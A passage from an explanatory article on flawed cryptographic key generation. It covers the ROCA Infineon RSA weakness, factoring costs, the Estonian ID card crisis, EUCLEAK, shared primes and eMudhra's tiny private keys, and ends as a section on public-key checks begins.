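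For 2,048-bit keys, the researchers chose an *M*′ of about 553 bits. That left about 21 billion (2^34.3) guesses, each of which took 0.212 seconds to test. An *M*′ closer to the 512-bit minimum would have needed fewer guesses, but the lattice calculation becomes much slower near that limit. The count of 21 billion already includes a saving from the fingerprint, which reveals the sum of the two exponents. The attacker therefore needs to search only half the range, chosen so that it must contain one of them.

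The team had to find *M*′ only once for each key length. After that, anyone could use the same value against every Infineon key of that length.

### Rebuilding the attack in a week

The researchers announced the flaw on 16 October 2017 and released a tool for testing keys, but they withheld the factoring method for two weeks to give users time to replace their keys. Bernstein and Lange, two outside cryptographers, tried to reconstruct the method from public information.

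Bernstein and Lange started with the tool's source code, which showed that an Infineon *N* always leaves a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, and 1, 10 or 26 when divided by 37. The numbers 1, 10 and 26 are the powers of 10 modulo 37, which suggested that the library was generating primes as powers of a fixed number. The title of the unpublished paper, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, hinted at the method of attack. They then downloaded public keys that people used for encrypted email and picked out those with the fingerprint. When divided by 2 × 11 × 37 × 97 × 331, these keys left only six different remainders, all powers of 65537 modulo that product.

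They had the main ideas within a day and sent the team working attack software within a week, without seeing any Infineon private keys. Their second version was 5–25% faster than the original attack. Most of the gain over their first version came from chaining, which reuses the result of one lattice calculation to shorten the next. They gained further speed from a 2016 finding by some of the team's members that Infineon's primes fall within a narrower range than their length requires, which reduces the search.

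A saving of 5–25% makes little difference to a key's security. The speed of the reconstruction matters more, because it shows that withholding the method protected users for days at most. Bernstein and Lange's "best guess" was that serious attackers had found the weakness years earlier and were secretly using it. They had no direct evidence of this, though the 2016 paper had already shown that Infineon's keys were visibly not random.

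### What it cost to factor a key

Nemec and colleagues measured the attack on one core of a 3 GHz Intel server processor from 2014 and estimated the price of renting similar machines from Amazon. Their times and prices are for the worst case, and breaking an average key takes half as long and costs half as much.

| Key length (bits) | Guesses | Time per guess | Total time on one core | Rental cost |
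|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2^19.2 | 0.012 seconds | 1.93 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 | 2^29.0 | 0.015 seconds | 97.1 days | $76 |
| 2,048 | 2^34.3 | 0.212 seconds | 140.8 years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 | 2^99.3 | 1,159 seconds | 2.84 × 10^25 years | $8 × 10^27 |
| 4,096 | 2^55.1 | 1.09 seconds | 1.28 × 10^9 years | $366 billion |

Factoring a vulnerable 2,048-bit key takes 140.8 years of processor time in the worst case, which is the basis for the commonly cited price of $20,000 to $40,000. The guesses don't depend on one another, so the work can be split between machines. With 1,000 cores, the worst case would take about 51 days.

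The team factored randomly chosen 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, but a random 2,048-bit key would have taken too much computing time. They instead generated 137,000 keys on an affected card, used the exported private keys to pick the 24 that needed the fewest guesses, and attacked those, finishing each within a week. The figure of 140.8 years is therefore an extrapolation, though a fairly safe one, because it is just the number of guesses multiplied by a measured time per guess.

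Rental prices overstate the cost for someone who wants to break many keys and can buy the machines. Nemec and colleagues estimated that such an attacker would spend $944 on electricity to break a 2,048-bit key in the worst case. The difference became important in Estonia, whose identity cards used the flawed keys, because officials called large-scale vote fraud inconceivable due to its cost. Bernstein and Lange traced this claim to an estimate of €60 billion for breaking all 750,000 cards, or €80,000 each, and replied that the true cost of an attack was thousands of times lower. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers had since reduced their own estimate to $20,000 per key.

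Goodin (2017), in *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed*, reported two of Bernstein and Lange's reasons: an attacker could buy specialised hardware, and breaking a tenth of the cards might be enough to swing an election. Dan Cvrcek, whose company Enigma Bridge had helped with the original research, told Goodin that breaking each key could cost less than $1,000.

A later master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *ROCA rünnaku optimiseerimine (CVE-2017-15361)*, made a larger improvement, cutting the worst case for a 2,048-bit key from 140.8 processor-years to 35.2 for 90% of keys and to 70.4 for the rest. According to the accompanying code, brunoproduit's *Implementation of the ROCA attack (CVE-2017-15361)*, the exponent that the attacker has to guess always had the same top bit and was usually even in keys exported from one model of Infineon card. Each pattern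 halves the search, so the attack is four times faster when both hold. At Amazon's 2017 prices, breaking most 2,048-bit keys would then cost about $10,000 at worst and $5,000 on average. Other Infineon chips may not produce keys with these patterns, so the saving might not apply to every key.

*Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited* (Švenda, 2025) still used the original figure of 140 processor-years for a vulnerable key, compared with about 6.4 × 10^15 for a random key of the same length. Given the thesis and cheaper computing since 2017, the original prices are best treated as upper limits.

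Factoring ordinary RSA keys has also become easier. In September 2026, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors, and factored an 896-bit challenge number. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this took ten days and about 30 years of graphics-processor time. A longer Infineon key, of 1,024 bits, takes at most 97 days on one ordinary processor core from 2014. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that AI agents had found a cheaper way to factor ordinary 1,024-bit keys. Properly generated 2,048-bit keys are still secure, but one made with Infineon's formula can be factored for thousands of dollars.

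### Why longer keys were not always safer

Extra length always makes a properly generated key harder to factor, but a 1,280-bit Infineon key was harder to break than a 2,048-bit one because *M* grew in jumps. The library used one *M* for all keys from 992 to 1,952 bits, a much larger one from 1,984 to 3,936 bits, and an even larger one from 3,968 bits.

Within each range of key lengths, *N* gets longer while *M* stays the same. Coppersmith's method needs a hint a quarter as long as *N*, so the surplus bits in *M* shrink as the key grows. A 1,024-bit key requires 256 bits, and *M* provides 475. A 1,280-bit key requires 320, so the attacker can remove fewer primes from *M* and must make many more guesses. A 1,952-bit key requires 488, which is more than *M* can provide, and the method stops working. At 1,984 bits, *M* jumps to 971 bits, while the requirement is only 496. Someone who chose a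 slightly longer key for extra safety could therefore have made it vulnerable to the attack.

CRoCS considered three ranges of key length practical to attack in 2017: 512 to 704 bits, 992 to 1,216 bits, and 1,984 to 2,144 bits. The last range includes the popular length of 2,048 bits. Keys of 3,072 and 4,096 bits were impractical to attack, but attacking the 4,096-bit key would have taken about 20 million billion times less work. For people who couldn't replace their chips, CRoCS gave 3,936 bits as an example of a safer length. Attacking a key that long requires a hint of 984 bits, slightly more than the 971 that *M* provides. CRoCS recommended this only as a last resort, because someone might improve the attack.

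### Good randomness and weak keys

Debian could generate secure keys again after restoring one line of code, but no source of randomness could have fixed the RSA keys generated by an Infineon chip. All of those keys had the flaw, including ones too long to factor in practice.

The two flaws also differed in what they cost attackers. An attacker could reuse Moore's lists of Debian keys against any number of machines, but had to pay to break each Infineon key separately because no two were alike. This expense protected people whose keys were worth less than the price of breaking them, but gave little protection to a key on which many others depended, such as a certificate issuer's.

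Infineon's flaw was narrower than Debian's in that it affected only the generation of RSA keys, and CRoCS knew of no problem with using them. The owner of an affected chip could generate an RSA key pair with OpenSSL on another computer, load it onto the chip and sign with it safely. By contrast, a single signature made on an affected Debian machine could expose even a securely generated DSA key. Elliptic-curve keys, including those for ECDSA, were also safe when generated on Infineon's chips, because the library did not need to find large secret primes to make them.

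## What the Infineon flaw broke: TPMs, identity cards and tokens

Infineon sold its chips to other manufacturers, which built them into laptops, identity cards and security tokens sold under their own names. These manufacturers could also use Infineon's library, which included a function for generating RSA keys. Infineon supplied the library only as compiled code, so they could not read the source code to see how the function chose primes.

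Some customers wrote their own code for the chip instead of using Infineon's library, so an Infineon chip did not always mean weak keys. Of the cards with Infineon chips that Nemec and colleagues examined, two of six programmable smart cards produced flawed keys, and none of six payment cards did. The team also found 15 flawed keys on web servers, and most of these keys began with values that Infineon's cards and TPMs never produced. This suggests that a second program built primes in the same way. Looking only for Infineon chips would have flagged some products without the flaw and might have missed some with it.

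### Affected products and their keys

The CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *Infineon RSA library does not properly generate RSA key pairs* (2017), listed 13 affected vendors, including Infineon, Dell, Fujitsu, Google, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo, Microsoft and Yubico, which makes the YubiKey security token. Attacking any of their products required the public key and enough money to factor it. The table shows what else an attacker needed.

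| Product | Weak RSA key | What it protected | What else an attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops with an Infineon TPM | Storage root key | Other keys, including one used to unlock the disk | The laptop |
| Laptops with an Infineon TPM | Endorsement key | The TPM's proof that it is a genuine chip | Contact with a system that trusts the TPM |
| Laptops with an Infineon TPM | Attestation key | Signed reports of the software running | Control of the laptop, or a way to answer in its place |
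| Chromebooks with Chrome OS before version 60 | Key generated in the TPM | User data stored on the device | The encrypted data |
| Estonian and Slovak identity cards | Login and signing keys | Access to online services, legal signatures | Nothing, not even the card or its PIN |
| YubiKey 4, versions 4.2.6 to 4.3.4 | Email (OpenPGP) and smart-card login (PIV) keys | Private messages, signatures, logins | To read messages, a copy of them; to forge signatures, nothing |
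| Some programmable smart cards | Any RSA key made with the library | Depends on the application | Depends on the application |

A TPM has room for only a few keys. It encrypts the rest with its storage root key and stores them outside the chip, so an attacker who factored the storage root key could decrypt all the others. Microsoft's disk encryption program, BitLocker, relied on this key. In one common setup, the TPM released the secret that unlocks the disk only after the user typed the correct PIN. A thief who had factored the storage root key could decrypt that secret without the PIN, but would still need a USB stick if the owner had set BitLocker to require one as well. Nemec and colleagues did not try the attack, because BitLocker's storage format is proprietary and factoring the 2,048-bit key would have been expensive.

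Manufacturers install a TPM's endorsement key at the factory, and the owner can't change it. An attacker who had factored it could create a new key on an ordinary computer and pass it off as one protected by the TPM. A company network that admitted only machines with genuine TPMs would accept that computer.

All the Infineon TPMs the team found in laptops introduced since 2013 made flawed keys. The researchers expected organisations would have to replace whole laptops, but several manufacturers, including HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu, released updates. Yubico does not allow changes to the software on a YubiKey 4, so it offered free replacements, as Linux Weekly News reported.

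The flaw did not affect every function of a YubiKey 4. Yubico's *Infineon RSA Key Generation Issue* lists U2F, a widely used second step for website logins, as safe. U2F allows only elliptic-curve keys, so it never used Infineon's RSA function. A token could therefore still protect its owner's web accounts even if an attacker willing to pay to break its RSA key could read the owner's encrypted email.

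### Counting the weak keys

On 16 October 2017, CRoCS reported about 760,000 confirmed vulnerable keys and estimated that the true number might be 100 to 1,000 times higher, or 76 million to 760 million. It gave no breakdown. The full paper, published two weeks later, accounts for about 79,000 flawed keys.

| Where the keys came from | Examined | Flawed | Practical to factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian citizens' cards | 130,152 citizens | 71,417 | 71,417 |
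| Estonian e-residents' cards | 4,414 e-residents | 4,414 | 4,414 |
| Email encryption (PGP) | About 9 million keys | 2,892 | 956 |
| Software developers on GitHub | 4.7 million keys | 447 | 237 |
| Web servers | More than 100 million certificates | 15 | 15 |
| Signers of Java software (Maven) | 16,959 keys | 5 | 0 |

Estonian identity cards probably account for most of the gap between 79,000 and 760,000. The researchers had sampled only about a tenth of citizens, and the government later suspended the certificates on 760,000 cards. The larger figure therefore probably includes cards known to have the flawed chip, as well as the keys the researchers had checked.

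Estimates of the worldwide total differ widely. The paper gives "at least tens of millions" of devices, while the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) gives at least 1 billion chips. Some of those chips may never have generated an RSA key. An exact count is impossible because most of the keys are not public. Anyone can download the world's PGP keys, but no such collection exists for TPMs or payment cards, so the team had to test individual laptops to estimate how common flawed TPMs were.

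Even a small number of flawed keys could matter, because some of the 447 found on GitHub belonged to developers who could change widely used software, including libraries that other projects depended on. Almost all the certificates for the 15 flawed web-server keys mentioned industrial control systems. The researchers found no flawed keys among those belonging to the certificate issuers that browsers trust or those that countries use to sign passport data. A flawed key in either group would have let attackers impersonate websites or forge passport data without breaking each victim's key.

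### How Estonia found out

The researchers told Infineon about the flaw on 1 February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before publishing. Infineon was to inform the affected companies. Estonia bought its cards from Gemalto, a Dutch company that used Infineon's chips, but the Estonian government heard nothing until 30 August, when the researchers contacted its Information System Authority directly.

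All Estonian identity cards issued since October 2014 had the flawed chip, as did residence permits and the cards of e-residents, foreigners who use Estonia's online services. Officials put the number of cards at 750,000 in their first warning and 800,000 in a later review, in a country of 1.3 million people. Estonians used the card to log in and sign documents for close to 5,000 public and private services, many of which no longer accepted handwritten signatures.

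The government announced the problem in early September. According to ERR News (2017), it recommended Mobile-ID, a system that keeps keys on a phone's SIM card and did not have the flaw. Officials described the risk to identity cards as theoretical and restricted access to the public-key directory. Schneier (2017), in *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card*, guessed that the problem was worse than politicians were saying. Restricting the directory made it harder to collect keys in bulk, but people who had already downloaded keys still had them. Digitally signed documents also normally include the signer's certificate, so anyone who had received a signed document had the signer's public key.

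Officials could have revoked all the certificates at once. According to *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020), which drew on 32 interviews with people who had handled the crisis, this would have disrupted health and tax services, financial transactions, and the system that government offices used to exchange documents. Vaba Eesti Sõna, an Estonian-American newspaper, also reported a legal objection that a theoretical risk was not sufficient grounds for revocation, although the cracking of an actual card would be.

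### New keys on the old cards

Estonian officials and companies had about two months to find a fix before the researchers published their method. The software company Cybernetica took part, and its account, *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, explains why the team rejected the more obvious options. Replacing the cards would have taken at least a year, because the government would have had to choose a new chip, get it certified and hand out new cards with the few staff available at police service points. Generating keys on another computer and loading them onto the cards would have avoided the flaw, but Estonia's rules for legally binding signatures required the card to generate its own keys and never release them. The team couldn't switch to longer RSA keys either, because the chip couldn't generate 3,072-bit ones.

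But the chip could generate elliptic-curve keys. The team chose P-384, a standard curve from the US agency NIST, mainly because operating systems and applications already supported it. Mobile-ID had switched to elliptic curves some years earlier, so most Estonian services could already check the new signatures. Estonia also had a system for updating cards over the internet, which it had used to replace certificates that contained coding errors. Cardholders with a card reader could update their card and get new certificates at home, while others could go to a police service point.

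After the researchers published their summary on 16 October, the Information System Authority issued a statement titled *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*. It still planned for people to update their cards at any time between November and the end of March. On 25 October, eight weeks after the researchers' warning, the authorities released the update and issued the last cards with the flaw. Full-scale updating started on 31 October and immediately ran into technical problems because the system had not been designed for so many cards.

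On 2 November, three days after the full paper came out, Prime Minister Jüri Ratas announced that the certificates on 760,000 cards would stop working at midnight the next day. According to Goodin, Ratas said the flaw had attracted attention because it affected cards and computers around the world. For the first weekend, the police let only people who needed the card for their work renew it. There were about 35,000 of them, including doctors and justice officials, according to the official site ID.ee.

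Estonia suspended the certificates instead of revoking them, so cardholders who had missed the deadline could still use the remote update. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reported 327,000 renewals by 8 December. The authority's final figures, in *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018), show that people had renewed 494,000 cards by the end of March, or 95% of those in electronic use. On 1 April, the government permanently revoked the certificates on almost 300,000 other cards. These cards remained valid as physical identity documents, and only about 30,000 of them had been used electronically in the previous year.

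Officials knew of no abuse of the flaw, but they could not rule out a small number of expensive attacks, because forgeries look genuine.

### The dispute with Gemalto

In 2018, the Estonian police, who issue the cards, sued Gemalto for about €300,000, alleging that it had failed to pass on the warning. According to ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto*, the police said that the contract required Gemalto to do so immediately, but that it confirmed the flaw only on 5 September 2017, a day after they had asked. Gemalto's representatives denied that they had failed to give notice.

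The police made a much larger claim, for €152 million, over a different fault. They accused Gemalto of generating the private keys for more than 74,000 cards outside the chip, in breach of the contract. (ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto* gives the number as more than 700,000, apparently confusing these cards with the ones that had the Infineon flaw.) Gemalto said it had been negotiating a settlement in good faith when the police broke off the talks, and it later filed its own claim for breach of contract.

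Keys generated outside the chip did not have Infineon's flaw, but whoever generated them could have kept copies. *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (Parsovs, 2020) found that the manufacturer had in several cases put the same private key on different people's cards, so those people could impersonate each other. The requirement to generate keys on the card was meant to prevent this, but it also made every cardholder depend on Infineon's code.

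### What Estonia learned

The Information System Authority concluded in its 2018 review that both the vendors and the international warning systems had failed. The warning systems were designed for incidents that had already caused harm, and nobody had yet shown that anyone had exploited this flaw. The Authority acknowledged that the damage would have been much greater if the card had not contained several cryptographic libraries. The elliptic-curve software, which Estonia had installed for other reasons, became the emergency replacement.

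Cybernetica recommended that Estonia rely less heavily on one identity system. Mobile-ID gained 26,000 users during the crisis but still had only 160,000, compared with 520,000 identity cards in electronic use. Some services did not accept Mobile-ID.

### Other countries' cards

The Authority listed ten other places whose identity documents had used chips with the flaw: Slovakia, Austria, Poland, Bulgaria, Kosovo, Italy, Taiwan, Spain, Brazil and Malaysia. According to its review, other countries revoked their certificates, whereas Estonia could suspend its own and let people repair their cards from home.

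In Slovakia, as in Estonia, signatures made with the identity card could replace handwritten ones. Nemec and colleagues had only two flawed Slovak cards to examine, so they could not tell whether the flaw affected all Slovak cards or just one production series. Estonia had a public directory, which let them sample more than 100,000 people. The directory would also have helped an attacker choose victims, but it showed Estonians much more clearly how large their problem was. Estonia's former president complained, in ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president* (2017), that other countries were staying silent about their own problems.

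### What limited the damage

Many owners of affected devices had good keys because they had generated them elsewhere. Yubico recommended making email keys on a computer and copying them to the token, so that the owner would have a backup if the token broke. People who followed this advice avoided Infineon's flaw by accident. Others had chosen 4,096-bit keys, which were flawed but took too much computation to factor. This is why only a third of the flawed PGP keys in the table were practical to break.

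The cost of factoring protected most of the rest. Factoring a 2,048-bit key cost $20,000 to $40,000, more than most thieves would have paid to unlock a stolen laptop. Estonian votes were a more plausible target for a foreign state. Linux Weekly News calculated that the leading party won the 2015 parliamentary election by about 30,000 votes, and that overcoming this margin at €1,000 to €2,000 a key would have cost €30 million to €60 million. The calculation assumes that about 60% of voters had flawed cards, as in 2017. By the March 2015 vote, Estonia had been issuing those cards for less than five months, so probably fewer than 100,000 were in use. The estimate is therefore more realistic for an election held in 2017.

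### EUCLEAK

CRoCS and the CERT Coordination Center both advised owners of affected chips to consider elliptic-curve keys, and Estonia switched to them. But the chips still used Infineon's code to sign with the new keys. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that this code had been leaking information about private keys for more than 14 years, so the leak already existed when people switched to elliptic curves in 2017.

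To make an ECDSA signature, the chip must divide by a secret nonce. In Infineon's code, how long the steps of this calculation took depended on the numbers involved. Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, held a probe near the chip and recorded its electromagnetic signals while it signed. The timing differences in the recordings revealed the nonce, and with it the private key.

Roche extracted a key from a YubiKey 5Ci. The attack took a few minutes with the device and about 24 hours of calculation, though Roche thought further work could reduce the calculation to less than an hour. The same leak appeared in a newer Infineon security chip and an Infineon TPM. NinjaLab concluded that the leak affected every Infineon security chip that ran Infineon's library, although NinjaLab had not tested the attack on products such as passports or cars.

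Once again, one supplier's mistake affected products sold under different names. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) covers the YubiKey 5, cheaper security keys and the YubiHSM 2, a device that protects keys for servers. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) covers a competing token, the iShield Key 1. Both companies rated the problem moderate because an attacker needed the device itself, specialised equipment and often other information, such as a PIN. But the skills required are not especially rare. Kondziela's *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (2025) describes how a team at the security company NCC Group reproduced the attack in two weeks.

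Switching to elliptic curves in 2017 was still a good decision. An attacker could break a flawed RSA key from another country with only the public key, whereas EUCLEAK required physical access to each victim's device. The renewed Estonian cards may have had the leak too, but an attacker would have had to get hold of a card and make it sign. The need for physical access protects people from strangers, but it gives much less protection when a device's owner wants to forge its signatures, because the owner of a computer can spend as long as necessary measuring its TPM.

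Changing the algorithm removed the known flaw, but users still depended on Infineon's code. In May 2024, four months before Roche published, Yubico replaced Infineon's library with its own in new YubiKeys. EUCLEAK does not affect those tokens, but they now all rely on Yubico's newer code.

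## Why tests miss weak keys and what finds them

Testers normally check whether random numbers look random and whether new keys work, but weak keys can pass both checks. Infineon's chips had passed formal security evaluations, and people used Debian's faulty package for 20 months before anyone reported the flaw. Several of the worst faults were discovered only when somebody collected public keys and looked for patterns in them.

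### Random-looking output from a small seed

Statistical tests search a generator's output for patterns. One test counts the ones. A million fair bits should contain about 500,000, and a count more than 1,000 away from that should occur less than 5% of the time. A noise source that produces too many zeros will therefore fail. Other tests count runs of identical bits or compare how often each short sequence appears.

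A software generator can pass the standard randomness tests even with a seed as small as 1 or 2, because it scrambles the seed into bits with no visible pattern. The binary digits of π also pass, although anyone can calculate them. Debian's generator had only about 32,768 possible starting states for a given program and type of computer, but each stream of numbers looked random by itself.

A tester can detect the shortage by restarting the generator many times and comparing the results. With 32,768 equally likely streams, 214 restarts give a better than even chance that two will match. But the method becomes impractical while seeds are still short enough to attack. A well-funded attacker could search every 64-bit seed, but a tester would need about 5 billion restarts for the same chance of a match.

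Developers also run known-answer tests, which feed in a fixed seed and compare the output with published values. These catch mistakes in the code that expands the seed, but they can't show whether the seeds on a real device are unpredictable. Debian's bug would have been caught by a test that compared the outputs from two different seeds of the same length, used with the same process number, because the outputs would have been identical. But to write that test, someone had to suspect that the generator might ignore its seed.

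### Weak keys that work

The obvious test of a new key pair is to sign something with the private key and check the signature with the public one. FIPS 140-2, a US standard for equipment that handles keys, required this test for every new signing pair. Infineon's keys passed such tests because their primes were prime and the arithmetic was correct.

Even a private key that is easy to guess can pass tests. *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* (Hanno Böck, 2026) describes keys from CompleteFTP, a file-transfer program that had swapped the public number *e* and the private number *d* on Linux. Almost all RSA key pairs use 65537 as *e*, so CompleteFTP's private key was a number that any attacker would try first. Signatures still worked because RSA's arithmetic gives the same result when the two numbers are exchanged. In the earlier example with *N* = 33, the owner could sign with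 3 and let others check with 7.

Elliptic-curve keys have a similar problem. The private key is a whole number *d*, and the public key is a point on a curve, calculated by adding together *d* copies of a fixed public point *G*. On P-384, a common curve, *d* can be any whole number from 1 up to a 116-digit limit. So 4 is a valid private key, and its public key, 4*G*, is a pair of very long numbers that look as random as anyone else's.

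Signing more documents would not expose any of these keys. A tester has to look for the particular weakness. For example, Infineon's keys always leave a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, while only a fifth of ordinary keys do. Ten ordinary keys would all show this pattern about once in 10 million attempts, so a tester who thought of dividing by 11 would have needed only ten keys from one card.

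### What the certificates covered

CRoCS reported that chips with the Infineon flaw held certificates under both FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria.

To certify a product under FIPS 140-2, a laboratory checks that it uses approved algorithms, tests itself when it starts, controls access to its keys and, at the higher levels, resists tampering. The standard also required the product to compare each block of output from its random number generator with the previous one and stop if they were identical. This check catches a generator that is stuck, but it doesn't detect one with too few possible seeds or a library that turns good random numbers into badly structured primes.

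Common Criteria is an international scheme in which a manufacturer specifies what its product should do and which attacks it should withstand, and a laboratory tests those claims. Infineon's chips were certified at level EAL 5+, which indicates how thorough the evaluation was rather than how secure the product is. The evaluated product could include the RSA library, and evaluators at this level examine source code, which Infineon's customers never saw. But the BSI, the German agency that certified the chips, routinely stated in its reports that it had not rated the strength of the cryptographic algorithms. An evaluator could therefore confirm that the library generated primes of the right length and protected them from physical attack without checking how many different primes it could generate.

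The narrow scope doesn't explain every miss. Smart-card evaluators look for leaks through timing and electromagnetic signals, yet Roche found that the EUCLEAK flaw had gone undetected through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. Nemec and colleagues partly blamed secrecy. They argued that keeping a design and its code closed delays the discovery of flaws, even when experts have certified both, so more devices are in use by the time someone finds the flaw.

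### Failures at the source of randomness

Modern processors have a noise circuit, and programs can request random bits from it with an instruction called RDSEED. The instruction returns a value and sets a flag to show whether the value is usable. If it isn't, because the circuit had nothing ready, the program should try again.

AMD (2025) reported that RDSEED on its Zen 5 processors could return 0 too often while the flag wrongly indicated success. A program that correctly checked the flag would still accept the zero as random. If it built a 128-bit seed from four 32-bit values, each false zero would remove 32 bits of entropy. The program couldn't recognise the error from one result, because a working circuit also returns 0 occasionally.

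The fault affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction but not the 64-bit form, so testing only the 64-bit form would have missed it. AMD learned of it from a public report on the Linux kernel's mailing list and published its bulletin on 23 October 2025, a little over a year after the first Zen 5 processors went on sale. Until users could install a fix, AMD suggested switching to the 64-bit form, hiding the instruction from programs, or treating every zero as a failure. Rejecting zeros rarely discards a valid result, since a working circuit returns a 32-bit zero only about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

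Sometimes the hardware works but the software doesn't use it. Coldcard wallets, small devices that store bitcoin keys, bypassed their hardware random number generator from 2021 until July 2026. Testing the generator chip would not have revealed this, because the numbers came from somewhere else. Also in 2026, five wallet apps turned out to share a fault in one function of CryptoJS, a JavaScript library of cryptographic code. Spreading money across several of these apps would have given little protection.

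### Devices that shared primes

In 2012, two groups of researchers independently found that thousands of devices on the internet had RSA keys that shared a prime with another device's key. Anyone who finds the shared prime can break both keys.

Small devices such as routers are prone to this fault. A router often generates its key when someone first switches it on, before it has collected much randomness. Two routers of the same model can start with identical pools of randomness and find the same first prime, *p*. While they search for the second prime, *q*, a clock tick or network packet may change one pool but not the other. The routers then choose different values of *q*, and their public keys look unrelated.

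Take the public numbers 187 and 253. Factoring either one alone would be hard if they were hundreds of digits long, but finding their greatest common divisor is easy at any length. Euclid's method divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders:

253 = 1 × 187 + 66
187 = 2 × 66 + 55
66 = 1 × 55 + 11
55 = 5 × 11

The last remainder before zero is 11, so both numbers are multiples of 11. Dividing each by 11 gives 187 = 11 × 17 and 253 = 11 × 23, and these factors are enough to compute both private keys.

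Lenstra, Hughes and colleagues (2012), in *Public Keys*, applied this method to 6.4 million different RSA numbers. They multiplied the numbers together in a tree, which let them test large groups at once and finish in hours. Comparing every pair would have taken about ten years on one processor core. They factored 12,934 of the numbers, which appeared in 21,419 certificates and email keys. One prime occurred in 4,627 different keys. In another group, nine primes appeared in all 36 possible pairs, as would happen if some product could make only nine primes.

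The team didn't reveal which devices or users had the weak keys. Heninger's group, which did the other study, traced most of the shared primes to routers, firewalls and similar equipment. The faults came from many manufacturers, so they had no common starting date.

### eMudhra's one-byte keys

eMudhra, an Indian company, issues certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. Like other issuers, it has a root key that browsers trust, and uses the root to certify intermediate issuers, which can then certify websites.

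On 30 April 2025, eMudhra created 24 intermediate issuers. Eight of them had private keys smaller than 256, according to Mozilla's incident report, as summarised in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (Markovic, 2026). *Compromised TLS Certificates* (Schneier, 2026) lists the eight keys as 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. To find them, an attacker only had to calculate *G*, 2*G*, 3*G* and so on, up to 255*G*, and compare the results with the public keys. Helme recovered the keys on a laptop, as described in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026).

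Six of the eight issuers were for websites and two for signing software. Seven had never gone into use and the other had not issued any certificates, so no customer's certificate depended on a weak key. But anyone with one of the six website keys could still have made a certificate for any site that browsers would accept. Another issuer, Sectigo, had also certified all eight in May 2025, which gave software a second reason to trust them.

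eMudhra had used hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices for generating and storing keys. Its modules had FIPS 140-2 certificates at Level 3, the second-highest level. eMudhra (2026) blamed a step in the procedure its staff had followed when they created the keys.

*Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes the company's fuller explanations to Mozilla and Google. The modules first generated good keys. eMudhra planned to copy these to data centres in the United States and Europe because some customers had rules about where their data could be kept, so staff added a rehearsal of the transfer. A script encrypted each key for transport (wrapping), decrypted it (unwrapping) and put it back into the module. The module then held two keys with the same label for each issuer. Staff did not realise the keys were different and used the weak one when they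 requested the issuer's certificate.

The explanation to Mozilla describes the labels as similar, while the one to Google describes them as identical. Neither explains how a number of more than 100 digits became a single byte. One engineer whom Schneier quotes guessed that someone had set a size parameter to 1, and another suspected that example code had accidentally got into production. eMudhra has appointed the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. Mozilla's public record of the incident, *eMudhra* (2026), was still open on 10 November.

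The modules' certificates could not have prevented the error, because they covered how the modules protected keys, and the fault arose in a script that eMudhra ran on top of the modules. Once the number 4 was inside a module, the hardware protected it like any other key. Two rounds of independent audits also missed the error.

eMudhra may have come close to finding the fault itself a month after creating the keys. Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2025) records that on 29 May 2025 the company published lists of revoked certificates for six new website issuers, and that the signatures on all six lists failed. Sectigo noticed and wrote to eMudhra on 3 June, but eMudhra's email filter quarantined the message. After a second warning, eMudhra concluded that staff had selected the wrong keys by hand. It signed the lists again on 6 June and automated the process.

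The six issuers appear to be the same ones whose keys later proved weak, and Mozilla's record of the 2026 incident links to the earlier report. If so, the staff may first have signed the lists with the good keys, which did not match the published certificates. The corrected lists must then have been signed with the weak keys, since only those signatures would match the certificates. eMudhra's new safeguard was to check every signature automatically, but signatures made with a weak key also pass that check.

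A researcher known as Wayne found the fault on 17 October 2026 by checking the keys in a public database of certificate issuers. To prove it, Wayne signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with all eight keys and sent the results to the browser makers. Mozilla blocked the certificates in Firefox within three hours, according to Jackson's (2026) post to Mozilla's security mailing list, *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*.

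### How long the faults lasted

| Fault | What went wrong | Period | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian OpenSSL | Generator ignored its seed | September 2006 to May 2008 | 20 months |
| Devices with shared primes | Too little randomness at first start | Before 2012 | Varied by product |
| EUCLEAK | Nonce leaked through timing during signing | Before 2024 | More than 14 years |
| ROCA | Library built primes from a formula | 2012 or earlier to early 2017 | About 5 years or more |
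| CompleteFTP | Error in arithmetic with large numbers | December 2016 to 2026 | About 9 years |
| Coldcard | Wallet bypassed its hardware generator | 2021 to July 2026 | About 5 years |
| AMD Zen 5 | RDSEED returned false zeros | 2024 to October 2025 | Up to 15 months |
| eMudhra | Script left weak keys in the hardware | April 2025 to October 2026 | About 18 months |

These are times until someone reported the fault. An attacker might have found it earlier and kept quiet.

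eMudhra's keys were about as weak as keys can be, and they were in public certificates that anyone could download, yet they went undetected for longer than the Zen 5 fault, which affected a few random values at a time. Someone reading a list of random numbers may notice too many zeros, but eMudhra's public keys looked normal until a person or program tried small private keys.

### Checks on public keys

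All of the following checks need only public keys, so an outsider can run them without the owner's help. Each has blind spots.

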